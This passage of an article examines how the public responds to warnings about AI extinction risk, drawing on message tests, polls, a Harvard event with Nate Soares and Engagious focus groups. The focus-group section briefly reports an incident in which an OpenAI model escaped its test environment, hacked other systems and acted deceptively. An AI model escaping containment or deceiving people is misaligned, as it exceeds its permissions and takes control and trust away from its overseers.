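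People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the colleagues work, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. People seem about equally worried about the two dangers when they consider each separately. They put the nearer one, the effect on jobs, first only when they have to choose.

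Even though jobs were the winning theme, people in focus groups rarely connected their strong concern about work with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A compelling message about jobs can therefore lead people to retrain instead of protest.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners, and the test supports the strategy they recommend. But they also consider extinction a real possibility and want policies to prevent it. They say extinction warnings did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they did not test these explanations for AI.

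*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did make people care about a danger to civilisation. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the film themselves, explain that its audience knew about Hiroshima and that many people still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, it is hard to make people care about extinction because they have nothing to compare it to, and that could change.

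### One argument

Two researchers ran a small, informal set of polls in 2024 to see whether arguments change people's estimates of the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or leave people with much less power. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main round. They gave an estimate, read one of eleven short arguments, said how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again.

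In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. A sample of 40 is tiny, but the result suggests that counterarguments, which warnings about AI usually draw, can cancel a warning's effect or even reverse it.

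One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It had the same introduction as the others but said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates, as a decoy should be, yet people rated it the third most compelling. They may have used "compelling" to mean that they agreed with it. The results for the 18 messages call for caution too, because that test also relied on what people found compelling.

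The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least. Its readers learned that experts put the risk at around 5%, while participants' estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who starts with a higher estimate than the experts has good reason to lower it. Hubinger's figure astonished a television presenter, but a typical participant in this poll already believed something similar. The comparison is rough because the poll counted a loss of power as well as extinction and set no time limit. People also gave lower estimates when they chose from a list of ranges than when they typed an answer.

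### An hour at Harvard

A longer discussion seems to have more effect than a paragraph. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at a public event at Harvard. He made his case for about 13 minutes, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised objections collected beforehand. Soares then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

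They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle one to the next one up. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

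| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' worry increased the most, and nobody who knew only a little beforehand became less worried. The self-described experts became less worried, but that result depends on two people. Unlike the readers in the 2024 poll, this audience became more worried even after hearing counterarguments. The obvious difference is that Soares was there to answer them.

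People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical of the public. Before the event, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. About 180 people came, and only half completed both surveys. Those who stayed to the end may have liked the talk more than those who left. Some may also have thought they were expected to give a higher number, although their answers were anonymous. There was no control group or later survey, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results. The event shows that an hour of blunt argument can shift the views of interested newcomers, at least in the short term.

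### A real incident

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes scripts that moved from current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to possible catastrophes and then to regulation.

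In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with this story and reports that it had a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

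This fits the explanation that extinction is hard to imagine without an example. It also suggests that distrust of the messenger weakens the warning, at least among conservatives. However, Engagious gives no sample sizes, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the second version openly admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, which prompted people to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That change may explain some of the improvement.

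Participants supported six specific measures, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for these measures may not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity. Conservatives, however, accepted such measures only grudgingly and disliked "more regulation" as a general idea.

### Honest or effective?

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists face a dilemma. They have to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but they also want to make the world better. For that they need public support, and so media coverage, which rewards "scary scenarios" and simple statements. He said each scientist must decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics have often quoted him without that last sentence,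 as if he had recommended exaggeration.

People who privately expect AI to cause extinction are often tempted to talk about something milder, because they suspect that saying what they believe sounds mad. Soares argued against this in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks listeners take the concern seriously when speakers state it plainly and present it as one shared by Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies, but treat speakers as cranks if they seem embarrassed by it. His evidence was mostly anecdotes from conversations, and the Harvard survey has since added some support.

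Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to lead with jobs and children instead. They argue that politicians act on what voters consider important, and that voters care about AI when it affects something they already worry about. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against more extreme dangers. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that the process could stop at parental controls.

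Which advice is better depends partly on the remedy. Safety tests and audits help against many harms, so a campaigner who wants those can honestly start with harms to children. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on superintelligence, and worries about jobs seem unlikely to lead voters to support one. A government could respond to those worries by paying for retraining, without restricting what AI companies build.

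Leading with jobs is honest if the speaker is concerned about jobs, but it becomes misleading when their main reason is extinction and the audience never hears about it. Campaigners who do this also risk being accused of hiding their motives if voters learn, for example, that a campaign about children was meant to help prevent extinction. Critics such as Jones already warn that people may have the opposite suspicion, that talk of extinction is a cover for everyday harms.

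The Engagious script avoids this problem because it begins with current harms but then covers catastrophe too. The order affects which reasons are emphasized, but an audience that hears the whole script still learns all of them.

In September 2026, one of the bluntest warnings yet that AI could cause extinction reached 100 million people overnight. This is evidence that such warnings can get people's attention, but the number of views doesn't show whether the attention will last or lead to action. Trippenbach and colleagues, writing ten months earlier, did not deny that bold messages attract attention, but they doubted that it would last or lead to action. They noted that three years of blunt warnings had produced no mass mobilisation, and that even searches for "AI extinction" remained very rare.

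Polls also leave it unclear how the public has received these warnings. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in a poll after the November 2026 midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more voters named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

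AI has probably become more important to voters, although the two surveys asked different questions in different countries. Soares could attribute the change to warnings about extinction, while Trippenbach and colleagues could point out that data centres are among the most concrete and local AI issues. Because the poll combined AI with data centres, it doesn't distinguish voters concerned about extinction from those concerned about a data centre near their town.
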